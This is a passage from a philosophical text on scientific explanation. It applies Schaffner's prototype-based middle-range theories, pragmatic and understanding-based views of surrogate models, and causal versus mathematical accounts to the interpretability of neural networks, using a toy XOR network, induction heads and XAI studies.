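As s goes from 0 to 3, the upper network outputs 0, 1, 0 and 0, so it detects exactly one active input. The lower network outputs 0, 1, 0 and 1, so it detects an odd number of active inputs. Like the original, both count the active inputs and then correct the count with units that turn on at higher thresholds. Anyone who understands the original can quickly work out the other two. The rival XOR network from the discussion of Popper subtracts one input from the other instead of counting, so it belongs to a different family.

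### The squid axon

Schaffner's main example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse. A nerve impulse, or action potential, is a wave of voltage that travels along a nerve fibre, or axon. It depends on rapid changes in how easily sodium and potassium ions can cross the fibre's membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley studied the squid's giant axon because it was much easier to experiment on than other nerves. They used a voltage clamp, which holds the membrane at a chosen voltage while the experimenter records the current.

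They represented the membrane as an electrical circuit with a capacitor and three resistors in parallel. The resistors stand for the paths taken by sodium, by potassium and by a small leakage current, and each is in series with a source of voltage. Ohm's law relates the currents to the voltages. For each ion, the Nernst equation gives the voltage of the source:

V = (RT/zF) · ln(Xo/Xi)

Here Xo and Xi are the ion's concentrations outside and inside the cell, z is its valence, T is the temperature, and R and F are physical constants.

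These laws don't determine how the resistances change during an impulse, which was the main thing Hodgkin and Huxley needed to know. They found out by fitting curves to the voltage-clamp data, and they preferred the simplest equation that would fit. A first-order equation was good enough for part of the potassium curve, but the beginning of the curve needed a fourth-order one. This is where the fourth power comes from in their equation for the total current:

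I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − VK) + gNa·m³h·(V − VNa) + gl·(V − Vl)

C is the membrane's capacitance, the g's are the maximum conductances of the three paths, and n, m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that change with voltage and time at the fitted rates.

To get from a patch of membrane to a travelling impulse, Hodgkin and Huxley combined this equation with a standard one for current in a cable. The result was too difficult to solve, so they assumed that the impulse moves at a steady speed. This left an equation they could solve numerically, though it took a lot of work in 1952. The solution had the shape of a real action potential. The data they had fitted came from membranes held at fixed voltages, so the shape and speed of a moving impulse were predictions rather than fits to the data.

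The equations look a bit like Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, but Maxwell's hold everywhere, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley fitted theirs to one kind of axon in one kind of animal. They thought equations of the same form might apply to other tissues, with very different values for some parameters. They also doubted that their equations gave a correct picture of the membrane. In his Nobel lecture, Hodgkin recalled that they had at first hoped for a definite molecular model but gradually realised that "different mechanisms could lead to similar equations".

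Schaffner calls the result an "emergent simplification", meaning that a simple pattern holds at an abstract level even though the molecules vary greatly. Two types of voltage-gated channel are enough for the squid's impulse, but neuroscientists have since found a great many others. Most of the genes for these channels belong to one related family, and the physiologist Bertil Hille gives this as a reason many findings about one type carry over to the others. Schaffner (2006), in *Theories, Models, and Equations in Biology*, therefore also calls the model an "emergent unifier".

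The impulse happens because sodium and potassium cross the membrane in a certain order, and Hodgkin and Huxley's model shows why that order produces a travelling wave. The model's fitted curves seem only to describe how the conductances change, as a strict mechanist might point out, but that doesn't show that the model fails to explain the impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley had a mechanism at the level of currents and only equations below that level. Brigandt, in *Explanation in Biology*, notes that some biologists combine mathematical and mechanistic explanation in the same work.

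### A worm following a smell

Schaffner's other example was less successful. In 1999 Thomas Ferrée and Shawn Lockery modelled how the roundworm *C. elegans* moves towards a chemical. They started with the way the worm swings its head and neck, and looked for a network of neurons that could control the swing. Their network has one neuron that senses the chemical at the tip of the nose, three in between, and two that drive the muscles on either side of the neck. Nobody had the synaptic data they needed for this worm, so they used data from a related worm, *Ascaris*. They also replaced the neurons' non-linear equations with linear approximations.

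Over five simulated minutes, the model worms left tracks that looked like those of real worms. Ferrée and Lockery also derived a simple rule relating how fast the worm turns to how the concentration at its nose is changing.

Still, other scientists have not taken up the model as widely as they took up Hodgkin and Huxley's. Schaffner tentatively suggests that this is because the model depends on one animal's wiring diagram. Hodgkin and Huxley's squid model is easier to extend because it describes a low-level process that occurs in many kinds of cell. If he is right, circuit models of neural networks may also be hard to extend, because a circuit is also a wiring diagram.

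### What laws still do

Schaffner keeps a role for laws. Ohm's law and the Nernst equation constrain models of the axon, even though nobody could derive a whole model from them. According to Lemoine, Schaffner's *Discovery and Explanation in Biology and Medicine* (1993) also treats evolution and biochemistry as general theories that apply to all living things. Most biomedical theories lie somewhere between these two.

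Middle-range theories have a kind of generality too. Craver, in *Structures of Scientific Theories*, reports that Schaffner distinguishes two senses in which a generalisation can be universal. In the first sense, it applies to every organism on earth, which few biological generalisations do. In the second, the same mechanism, starting from the same conditions, always has the same effect. A generalisation about a mechanism found in only one species of squid can be universal in the second sense, and biologists can then say what would happen in any other animal that had the mechanism. Neural networks meet this second condition almost trivially. Any network with the toy network's weights would compute XOR, however many such networks there were.

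But scientists rarely have an exact copy of the prototype. Schaffner says that biologists usually extend a prototype to another organism by analogy, whereas a physicist would put new initial conditions into the same equations. Biologists use the analogy to decide what to look for, and experiments to find out how much of it holds.

In the 1993 book, as Lemoine describes it, an explanation consists of a model whose parts are linked by sequences of events, most of them causal. The form of the model, whether equations, a diagram or even a metaphor, matters little provided that it picks out the same class of systems. The model must resemble the real system but need not match it exactly. This requirement is weaker than that of Hempel and Oppenheim, who wanted every premise to be true. It is stronger than requiring correct predictions, because the model's mechanism is supposed to resemble the real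 one. Schaffner's position therefore seems moderately realist, though his favourite example is a model whose inventors doubted that their picture of the membrane was right.

### Objections

The philosopher Frederick Suppe argued that none of this is unique to biology. Physicists also have many models under one theory. The pendulum, for instance, is a special case of Newton's laws, and mutant operons might likewise be special cases of a general theory of operons. According to Lemoine, Schaffner's 1993 book answers that a special case in biology, unlike one in physics, may lack some properties of the general theory. For example, when biologists found that the hereditary material in retroviruses is RNA, they kept the theory that hereditary material is DNA and recorded retroviruses as an exception.

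Schaffner compares such a theory to a form with slots, like an "object" in computer programming. Every organism must have something in the slot for hereditary material, but the entry can vary. This answers Suppe, but the only claim that now holds without exception is that every organism has some hereditary material, which is much weaker. A claim this weak was still useful in the squid case, because the form of the equations carried over even where the numbers didn't.

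Craver credits Schaffner with being the first to recognise that biological theories have this structure, but he raises a different objection, that Schaffner stopped "a hair's breadth away" from seeing that many of these theories describe mechanisms. Without that step, Schaffner's account gives no way to distinguish patterns that explain from patterns that don't. The objection has less force against Schaffner's later papers, where he freely refers to prototypical mechanisms. His view there is close to Craver's, and he mainly adds an account of how a description of one mechanism helps with the next.

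It is also unclear what makes something a prototype. Lemoine points out that it may be the most typical case or just the first one scientists discovered. Diseases that follow Mendel's simple rules became the model for genetic disease because they were clear, but many genetic diseases don't follow those rules.

Winther (2009), in *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction*, criticises another part of Schaffner's work, his account of how one theory reduces to another. Because an older theory is usually somewhat wrong, Schaffner required scientists to deduce a corrected version of it from the newer theory, using rules that match the terms of the two theories one to one. Winther argues that the corrected version has to be close to both theories, which is impossible when they differ as much as classical and molecular genetics do.

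The toy network shows the difficulty. "On if any input is on, but not both" was a good description until someone set the second hidden unit to 0.75. A description that follows from the weights in every case would have to be something like "the output is the first unit's activation minus twice the second's". This replacement omits ANY and BOTH, which made the original easy to understand.

Winther's argument is about reduction, so the account of middle-range theories could hold even if he is right. Schaffner presents the squid model as an emergent explanation rather than a reductive one. Hodgkin's remark also implies that one-to-one matching would fail for this model, since several molecular arrangements could correspond to the same term in its equations. Winther thinks that parts of theoretical biology do aim at deductions between mathematical structures, so the Euclidean Ideal may be a reasonable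 aim there even if it describes physiology poorly.

### Circuits as prototypes

Schaffner wrote about organisms and did not apply his account to neural networks himself, but it is easy to do so. A circuit found in one model would be a prototype, and researchers would look for similar circuits in other models without assuming that any is identical. How common similar circuits are would then be an empirical question. Craver says the same of descriptions of mechanisms in general, which may apply to everything, to nothing or to any number of cases in between.

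Ion channels resemble each other because their genes have a common ancestor, so biologists have a reason to expect the resemblance. The analogy with neural networks is weak here, because two networks that start from different random weights have no common ancestor. If they end up with similar circuits, the cause must be similar data, architectures and objectives, much as sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both swim. Versions of one model fine-tuned from the same weights are more like biological relatives.

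The best-known prototype is the induction head. Heads are the parallel parts that make up an attention layer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it, which would explain the "Sally" after "Aunt" in the earlier example. It usually depends on a head in an earlier layer that records which word came before each word.

Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for these heads in 34 language models at many points in training. In models with at least two layers, the heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models, which have no earlier layer for the preparatory head, did not show this sudden improvement. Ablations gave good evidence that induction heads were responsible for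 the improvement in small models without MLPs, but the evidence for larger models was mostly correlational.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer with Mamba, a type of language model that has no attention and carries information forward in a running state. They found that most sparse-autoencoder features in one model had similar counterparts in the other. Mamba also had an induction circuit, but it stored the information about each word one position later. Mamba's circuit is almost exactly what Schaffner would call a variation on a prototype.

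Individual neurons recur much less. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared the neurons of five GPT-2 models over 100 million tokens. The models differed only in their random starting weights, but only 1–5% of the neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. So whether networks are alike depends a good deal on which parts one compares. Winther makes a similar point in *Parts and theories in compositional biology* about organisms, which anatomists and developmental biologists divide into different parts.

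Researchers have also disagreed about whether two networks share a mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They found that small changes in the set-up led to different algorithms. Both kinds of network place the numbers on a circle, but one adds the two numbers' angles and the other averages their positions. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the different solutions are versions of one more abstract algorithm, which they also find in deeper networks. Both papers could be right, since two networks may differ at one level of description and agree at a higher one, which is close to the view Hodgkin came to hold of his equations and the membrane.

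A part that recurs across models may not be equally important in all of them. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 language models to find which ones the models need to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. The models, especially the larger ones, depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, rather than on induction heads. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads therefore do recur, but their importance in a small model is a poor guide to their importance in a large one.

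This evidence is probably somewhat biased. A researcher who searches a new model for induction heads will find the parts that resemble the prototype and may miss a mechanism that nobody has described yet.

### What one would expect on each view

Suppose someone proposes a law that every transformer with two or more layers forms induction heads when it trains on ordinary text. On a strict covering-law view, a single exception would refute this law, as Neptune refuted Bode's formula, and explanations that relied on it would fail too. On Schaffner's view, the exception would limit the prototype's scope without discrediting the explanations of networks that do have induction heads. Researchers would want to know what was different about the network that didn't form them.

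Schaffner's account also gives some reason to expect that abstract descriptions will apply to more networks than detailed ones, and that networks with similar architectures and training will differ in fewer ways. The results on neurons and on modular addition fit the first expectation fairly well. A covering-law theorist could accept both patterns after discovering them, but the DN schema gives no reason to look for them because it has no way to represent partial resemblance.

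These expectations are so loose that a determined defender could call almost any circuit a variant of almost any other. To prevent this, researchers need to say in advance which parts of a mechanism may vary. For induction, they could allow the position where a network stores information to vary, but require every variant to copy from earlier in the same text. A network that continues "Aunt" with "Sally" because it memorised the phrase in training would then not count as a variant. Researchers can test for copying by giving the network a passage of random words twice. A network with an induction mechanism should predict the words much better the second time, and memorised phrases would not help it do so.

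## The understanding view: useful models that need not be true

Schaffner let a model differ from its target in many details, provided that their mechanisms were similar. Some philosophers require less and think a model can help people understand a neural network even if the model is false in important ways. They judge the model by what people can do with it.

### Whether explanations must be wrong

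In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects to explaining networks with simpler models. She writes that such explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the network and make the network unnecessary.

By "explanation" Rudin means a surrogate model. Even for surrogates, the argument has a gap, because a surrogate can match a network's outputs without being the same network. The rule "output 1 when exactly one input is on" matches the toy XOR network in all four cases, but it has no hidden units or weights.

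Rudin could reply that anyone who has the rule can use it instead of the network. She thinks this is often possible in practice. For example, American courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate. This is a good reason not to use a black box, but it doesn't show that every simple description of one must be false.

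A description can also stay true by leaving things out. "When both inputs are on, the second hidden unit cancels the first" is true of the toy network and much shorter than a list of its weights. It can't replace the network, because it doesn't cover the other inputs. Rudin's argument therefore applies to complete substitutes, not partial descriptions.

An explanation can also leave out too much, as another of Rudin's examples shows. She compares two saliency maps for the same photograph, one showing the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same. They may correctly show which parts of the image the network used, but they don't explain why it would choose one label over the other.

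Rudin also objects to surrogates on practical grounds. A surrogate that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong has little reason to rely on it in any particular case. Agreement about outputs is also not enough, because the surrogate may depend on different variables from the original model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

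### Understanding without a true explanation

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees that nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque network's decisions, but he thinks surrogate models can still provide understanding. He compares them to a subway map, which gets the distances and the routes of the tunnels wrong but must show the right lines, stations and intersections. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such representations "true enough". They may be approximately true, or false only in respects or cases that don't matter for the purpose at hand.

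Páez sets three conditions for a good surrogate. It must fit the network accurately and reliably enough, it must come with adequate information about where it fails, and its intended users must be able to follow it. The first and last conditions often conflict, because a decision tree usually has to grow to become more accurate, which makes it harder to follow. A busy doctor may need a simpler tree than an engineer with more time. Páez notes that a well-known survey of these methods includes no experiments on how long people take to understand a surrogate.

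Many philosophers accept that one can understand a whole subject while believing some falsehoods about it, but they are stricter about understanding *why* something happened. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who thinks vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. He doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate the collapse of a bridge. Newton's theory is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to say the engineer therefore can't understand why the bridge fell.

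The two examples seem compatible. Newtonian physics is very nearly right about bridges, and the engineer's claim about which part gave way may be exactly true, whereas the house owner is wrong about the cause itself. Philosophers whom Páez calls moderate factivists can accept both verdicts, because they require only the central claims to be true. On their view, a surrogate that is slightly off could still help someone understand a decision, but one that names the wrong features is like the story about the vandals.

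### Answering what-if questions

In the later chapter in which he criticised covering-law explanations of networks, Páez draws on philosophers who treat understanding as an ability. For Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, someone understands a phenomenon if they can correctly infer what would have happened under different conditions. Henk de Regt gives the example of a student who has learned that carbon dioxide causes global warming. She doesn't understand the warming until she has a theory or model of the climate that connects it to carbon dioxide.

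De Regt adds that a theory has to be intelligible to the people who use it, and that standards of intelligibility change. Seventeenth-century physicists found forces intelligible only if they acted by contact. After Newton's theory of gravitation succeeded, physicists came to regard action at a distance as a model of intelligibility.

These philosophers disagree about whether understanding must be factive. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that it must, whereas de Regt asks only that people's inferences be consistent and fit the evidence. Páez sides with de Regt, partly because many claims about what would have happened can't be checked. That reason is weaker for neural networks than for the climate, because anyone with access to a network can change an input or a hidden unit, run it again and see what it does.

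The toy network shows how much the what-if test demands. Suppose someone fits a linear surrogate, a + b1·x1 + b2·x2, by making the total squared error over the four inputs as small as possible:

a² + (a + b2 − 1)² + (a + b1 − 1)² + (a + b1 + b2)²

When x1 is off, the network's two outputs are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. When x1 is on, they are 1 and 0, which also average 0.5. Each combination of inputs occurs once, so the best slope b1 is the difference between these averages, which is zero. The same goes for b2. With both slopes zero, the best constant a is the average of all four outputs, so the surrogate predicts 0.5 whatever the inputs are.

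| Question | Network | Linear surrogate | "1 when exactly one input is on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output for (1,0)? | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| What if x2 were on as well? | It falls to 0 | It stays at 0.5 | It falls to 0 |
| What if h2 were set to 0 for (1,1)? | It rises from 0 to 2 | No answer | No answer |

This surrogate is as simple as possible, but the user can't learn anything from it about any particular case. Switching a single input always changes the network's output, but the surrogate always predicts no change. The calculation is correct, since neither input makes a difference *on average*, but a user would probably wrongly conclude that the network ignores its inputs.

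Someone who knows the rule in the last column can predict every output and answer every question about switching inputs. They can't answer questions about the hidden units from the rule alone, so they understand which function the network computes but not how. Páez calls this functional understanding and thinks it falls short of what explainable AI is for. Saying that someone "understands the network" is therefore not enough without saying which what-if questions they can answer.

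Linear surrogates are more accurate over a narrower range of inputs. For XOR, as shown earlier, x1 + x2 is exact when the inputs sum to at most 1, and 2 − x1 − x2 is exact when they sum to more than 1. A single linear surrogate for all four inputs is useless because it averages a rising line and a falling one.

### Idealisation and deception

Popper thought that every model is false. Philosophers such as Elgin and Angela Potochnik argue that deliberate falsehoods, or idealisations, contribute to scientific understanding as well as making models easier to use. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, illustrates this with the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, temperature and quantity, and treats its particles as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the relation. By leaving the interactions out, physicists show that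 they don't matter under those conditions. Physicists use a different equation at high pressure, where the interactions do matter.

Michael Strevens holds that a good idealisation keeps the factors that make a difference to the outcome and distorts only the others. Will Fleisher argues that surrogate models such as LIME's are idealisations of this sort, because they simplify the network, identify the features that made a difference and focus on one causal pattern. Sullivan agrees that LIME's users may be aiming for such idealisations, but questions whether they achieve them.

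She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as if it travelled only 5 km, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. It therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later had to remove the 5 km limit. Both models contain falsehoods, but the Dutch one misrepresented how much each source contributed, which is something people wanted to learn from it.

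Sullivan turns Strevens's idea into tests for surrogates. Her "map" rule requires a surrogate to give the same output as the network for every input. Her "elimination" rule requires the network's decision to stay the same when any selection of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant is removed from the network's input.

The toy network's linear surrogate fails both tests. It never gives the right output, so it fails "map". It also fails "elimination", because it treats both inputs as irrelevant when they aren't. If removing an input means setting it to 0, removing just one input from (1,1) changes the network's output from 0 to 1, although removing both leaves it at 0. The rule "1 when exactly one input is on" passes both tests, though it passes "elimination" only because it doesn't treat either input as irrelevant.

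Both rules concern only inputs and outputs, so they can't distinguish the toy network from its rival. One could extend "elimination" to the inside of a network by removing the hidden units that a circuit omits.

LIME does not do well by these standards, and neither does SHAP, another method that scores feature importance. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method of this type agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. She knew of no experiment that tests "elimination" directly. But in 2020 Slack and colleagues made LIME and SHAP miss the feature that mattered most to a classifier. They were trying to fool the methods, so their result shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

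Whether a distortion is acceptable also depends on what the user wants. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's sex, although paying off a debt would also have reversed the decision. "Pay off the debt" is then correct advice, but it hides the main reason if the bank gives it as an answer to "Why was I refused?" Sullivan would allow the bank to give the advice if it makes clear that the advice does not explain the decision.

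Sullivan also suggests using several surrogates together, much as chemists use two models of chemical bonds with conflicting assumptions. The attacks Slack and colleagues designed for LIME didn't work against SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But conflicting accounts of one decision tend to confuse people, so Sullivan thinks this approach may suit only engineers auditing a model.

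A model may even teach people something without resembling its target. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) cites Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which markers on a grid move until, say, a third of their neighbours are of the same type. Schelling's model undermined the belief that segregated housing must result from strong prejudice, though it didn't show how any real city became segregated. Similarly, the rival XOR network shows that a network can compute XOR without counting its inputs, even though the original network does count them.

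### Whether people can do more with these models

If understanding is an ability, experimenters can measure it. Páez describes a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, who gave people saliency maps for an image classifier and asked them to predict its output for new images. The maps helped very little. In 2021 van der Waa and colleagues tested whether people could identify the factor that decided a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. People who saw counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the advice, did no better at either task than people who saw no explanation. People who saw rules did better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice.

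Páez uses these results to argue for general surrogates, such as decision trees, over explanations of single cases. An older study by Lim and colleagues supports him, since people understood decision rules better than counterfactual explanations. But the 2021 result is a problem for him too, because on the what-if view prediction is the better measure of understanding, and the rules didn't improve prediction.

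More recent work points to a conflict between accuracy and usability. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that identifies fake reviews, warns that explanations faithful to the model may seem opaque or arbitrary to users. Explanations that resemble those people give each other seem more useful to users, but may have little to do with what the system did.

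There is some evidence that interpretability models help people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016, used it on a classifier that could tell wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on snow in the photographs, so it would have failed on pictures taken elsewhere. This is a good case for the understanding view because LIME's linear surrogate showed users what they needed to know, even though it did not accurately describe the network's arithmetic.

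Rudin's experience predicting electrical failures in New York City supports her preference for models that need no surrogate. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms she and her colleagues tried differed by at most 1% in performance. But being able to interpret the results helped them correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

### When a false model feels right

The main objection to the understanding view is that a false model can make people feel that they understand a network when they don't. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that researchers choose images that make their methods look convincing, such as images where the method highlights the parts of an object that a person would look at. Researchers may then fit their methods to human intuition rather than to the network.

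Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people's tendency to overtrust explanations makes them vulnerable to output that follows the recommended practices of explainable AI, and demonstrate this in a user study. Explanations can also deceive without anyone intending it. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) traces deceptive explanations to technical limitations, cognitive biases and organisational priorities as well as to malice. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that a convincing explanation can lead someone to follow a harmful output, and that an unfaithful one can lead them to reject a good output.

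Defenders of the understanding view can reply that they judge understanding by how well people perform, not by whether they feel enlightened. Ylikoski calls understanding "a behavioral concept" for this reason. Someone who finds a surrogate model illuminating but then predicts the network's outputs wrongly hasn't understood the network, and the surrogate has failed by the view's own criterion.

This is a fair reply, but users seldom take a test before they rely on an explanation, so they depend on other people's tests and on clear information about where a surrogate works. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) similarly recommends treating these methods as rigorously tested diagnostic tools, not as solutions to the black-box problem. For the toy network, the explanation "x1 + x2, for inputs that add up to no more than 1" is harmless. Without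 the restriction, a user would expect an output of 2 for (1,1), where the network outputs 0.

The reply also gives truth a larger role than it first seems to. If a surrogate must give true answers to its users' what-if questions, the two sides disagree only about its other claims, such as the claim that the network is linear. The ideal gas law is good evidence that some of those claims can be false. But the law is useful because its false assumption leads to nearly true conclusions, and there would be no reason to use a surrogate without true conclusions.

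### Pragmatic interpretability

Some researchers who study the inside of language models have also started to judge their methods by results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a recent shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", whose supporters try to improve scores on measurable tasks, such as making a model refuse harmful requests, rather than explain a model's behaviour from its internals. This approach guards against being misled by the feeling of insight, because a method that does no better on the task than one that needs fewer resources cannot be called more useful, however illuminating its output looks.

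Joshi and colleagues cite successes as well as failures. Researchers have used concepts from inside a chess program to improve the play of grandmasters. They have also made language models refuse requests by adding a particular direction to the activations. But a probe can read a property accurately from a model's activations even when pushing them along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Ablating a circuit can suppress a behaviour on the test prompts, but the circuit can still be unreliable on other kinds of prompts.

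Joshi and colleagues take such failures to show that a good score needs to come with an account of when the success will carry over. Suppose changing the activations at some layer makes a model refuse the harmful requests in a test set. Researchers can conclude that the change works under those conditions, but not yet that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the change will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

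The toy network has the same problem. If the test inputs are (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), then "1 if any input is on" and "1 when exactly one input is on" both get a perfect score, but only the second is right about (1,1). Someone who knew what the second hidden unit does could have chosen correctly without testing (1,1).

The network has only four inputs, so an instrumentalist could say that the researchers should have tested the fourth. But nobody can test a language model on every prompt it will receive, which gives even someone who cares only about usefulness a reason to want true claims about what happens inside it.

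## Whether explanations of a network are causal or mathematical

For the input (1,1), setting the toy network's second hidden unit to 0 changes the output from 0 to 2. Most interpretability researchers would say that the unit had been lowering the output, which is a causal claim. But the change can also be described as arithmetic: 2 − 2·1 = 0 and 2 − 2·0 = 2, and nobody thinks that one number causes another. Philosophers disagree about whether the causal or the arithmetical description belongs in an explanation of a network.

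### Salmon's causal processes

In 1984 Wesley Salmon proposed that explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. As Páez summarises the account, this structure consists of causal processes and the interactions between them. A causal process carries its own structure, or a mark made on it, continuously through space and time. A moving car is a causal process because a scratch on its door travels with it, but the car's shadow isn't, because a bend made in the shadow by a kerb disappears once the shadow has passed. An interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other, as colliding particles do. The account works well for the flagpole, since light travels past the pole to the ground and not the other way.

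Erasmus and colleagues apply Salmon's account to their mammogram network by treating the operations of each layer as causal processes and the signals between nodes as interactions. Páez objects that this is "purely analogical", because one unit passes a number to the next, not a physical quantity. The computer's circuits do contain causal processes, but he thinks nobody could match them to the steps of the calculation. He also cites Juan Durán's argument that each run of a program uses different physical elements. He similarly denies that networks contain mechanisms, since the new mechanists require parts and activities to have a place in space and time.

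The objection works against a literal reading of "signals between nodes", but it is less convincing about the circuits. A program that runs a network has to track where in memory it stores each activation to use it in the next step. The location may change from run to run, but the program still tracks it.

Salmon's account has a worse problem with networks, which is relevance. The idle third unit, h3, has an outgoing weight of zero, so it makes no difference to the output. But the chip still fetches h3's activation, multiplies it by zero and adds the result to the output, so an unbroken chain of real causal processes runs from h3 to the output.

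### Causes as things one could manipulate

Páez suggests that Woodward's interventionism would have served Erasmus and colleagues better, because it doesn't depend on physical processes. On this view, X causes Y if some manipulation of X would change Y while other things stay fixed. Woodward sets four conditions on the manipulation. Here they are for a researcher who overwrites h2 with 0 when both inputs are on:

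- Overwriting changes h2.
- While it lasts, h2 doesn't depend on the inputs.
- It affects the output only by way of h2.
- It isn't correlated with anything else that affects the output by another route.

Overwriting h2 meets all four conditions. Switching off x1 also changes h2 from 1 to 0, but it fails the third condition because it lowers h1 as well. The output then becomes 1 instead of 2, so attributing the whole change to h2 would misstate its effect. The idle unit, h3, is now no longer part of the explanation, because no value of h3 would change the output.

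Buckner and Millière (2024), in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, argue that manipulations such as activation patching give researchers insight into a network's causal structure. In this common method, researchers copy an activation from one run of the network into another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates it with a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies, using one run on the sound of a vacuum cleaner and one on the sound of rain. If the patch shifts the prediction, researchers count the activation as causally responsible.

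Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that deep networks are too complex to explain causally. He discusses attention weights, which seem to show how much a network relies on each word of a text. In 2019 Jain and Wallace changed these weights in a network that rated film reviews, so that the uninformative word "was" appeared important instead of "waste". The network gave the same score, and they concluded that attention weights don't explain the output. Grimsley agrees with their conclusion but not with their reasoning. He argues that the nodes of a deep network are so interconnected that nobody can change one in isolation, so there is no pattern of counterfactual dependence to discover.

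This seems to rest on a misunderstanding of what a surgical change is. Overwriting an activation changes the activations that depend on it, but those changes are its effects, and the rest of its layer and every earlier layer stay the same. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems whose causal relationships people already know, which is nearly the opposite of Grimsley's point.

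Grimsley's objection is stronger when researchers want to manipulate a concept. Joshi and colleagues warn that a direction in a model's activations may combine several concepts. If researchers push the activations along a direction they call "refusal", they may also change the model's politeness. The edit to the activations is exact, but it fails Woodward's third condition as an intervention on refusal.

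### Buijsman's account without causes

In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (2026), Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that one can keep nearly all of interventionism without treating the explanations as causal. He used Woodward's causal framework in earlier work on explaining AI, but now holds that machine learning systems are abstract objects, for two reasons. First, textbooks present machine learning as fitting a function to data, and people want the function's behaviour explained. Second, a network is software, which several philosophers regard as a specification that many machines can run. On his view, then, a network strictly speaking contains no causes, although any computer that runs it does.

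Buijsman replaces causes with counterfactual dependence. The output depends on the input because a different input could have given a different output. This is awkward in mathematics, where truths are necessary. The toy function gives h2 = 1 for (1,1), so "if h2 had been 0 for (1,1)" seems to describe an impossibility. Buijsman borrows a solution from Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, who allow impossible situations and assess such a claim by looking at those most similar to the actual one. For networks, a simpler option is to replace the equation for h2 with "h2 = 0" and calculate what the new function gives. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, similarly define interventions as operations that turn one model into another.

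Buijsman then removes the word "cause" from Woodward's four conditions and finds that changes to a network's inputs, data or internal parts can still meet them. But he needs a reason why explanations work in only one direction, because equations can be read both ways. In Marc Lange's example, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 isn't divisible by 3. But if each child has 7 and 2 are left over, one can also calculate that there were 23 strawberries.

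Some philosophers reply that the backward claims are indefinite. If the toy network's output for (1,1) had been 1, the input might have been (0,1) or (1,0). Buijsman rejects this reply because some tools find the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. These tools return a single answer once someone has decided how to measure the size of a change. If changing x1 counts as smaller than changing x2, the answer here is (0,1).

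Buijsman's own solution is that software has a built-in order. The program calculates the output from the hidden units, and changing the output at the end of a run doesn't alter the input. Order in time isn't quite enough, since a program may calculate h1 before h2 although neither depends on the other. Buijsman adds that a program uses one value to determine another, which does give the right direction. He also says that we can rely on the direction of causation in the computers that run the program. If the direction comes from there, his account still depends on causes.

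The account is least convincing about training. Some facial recognition systems were much less accurate for people with dark skin because most of the faces in the training data were light-skinned. Buijsman treats this as another non-causal explanation. But a function, considered as pure mathematics, doesn't come into existence when somebody trains a network. The choice of photographs explains why a company ended up with a file that computes this function rather than a better one, and collecting photographs seems an ordinary cause of that. Buijsman could say that software is an abstract object that people create, but creating something looks a lot like causing it to exist.

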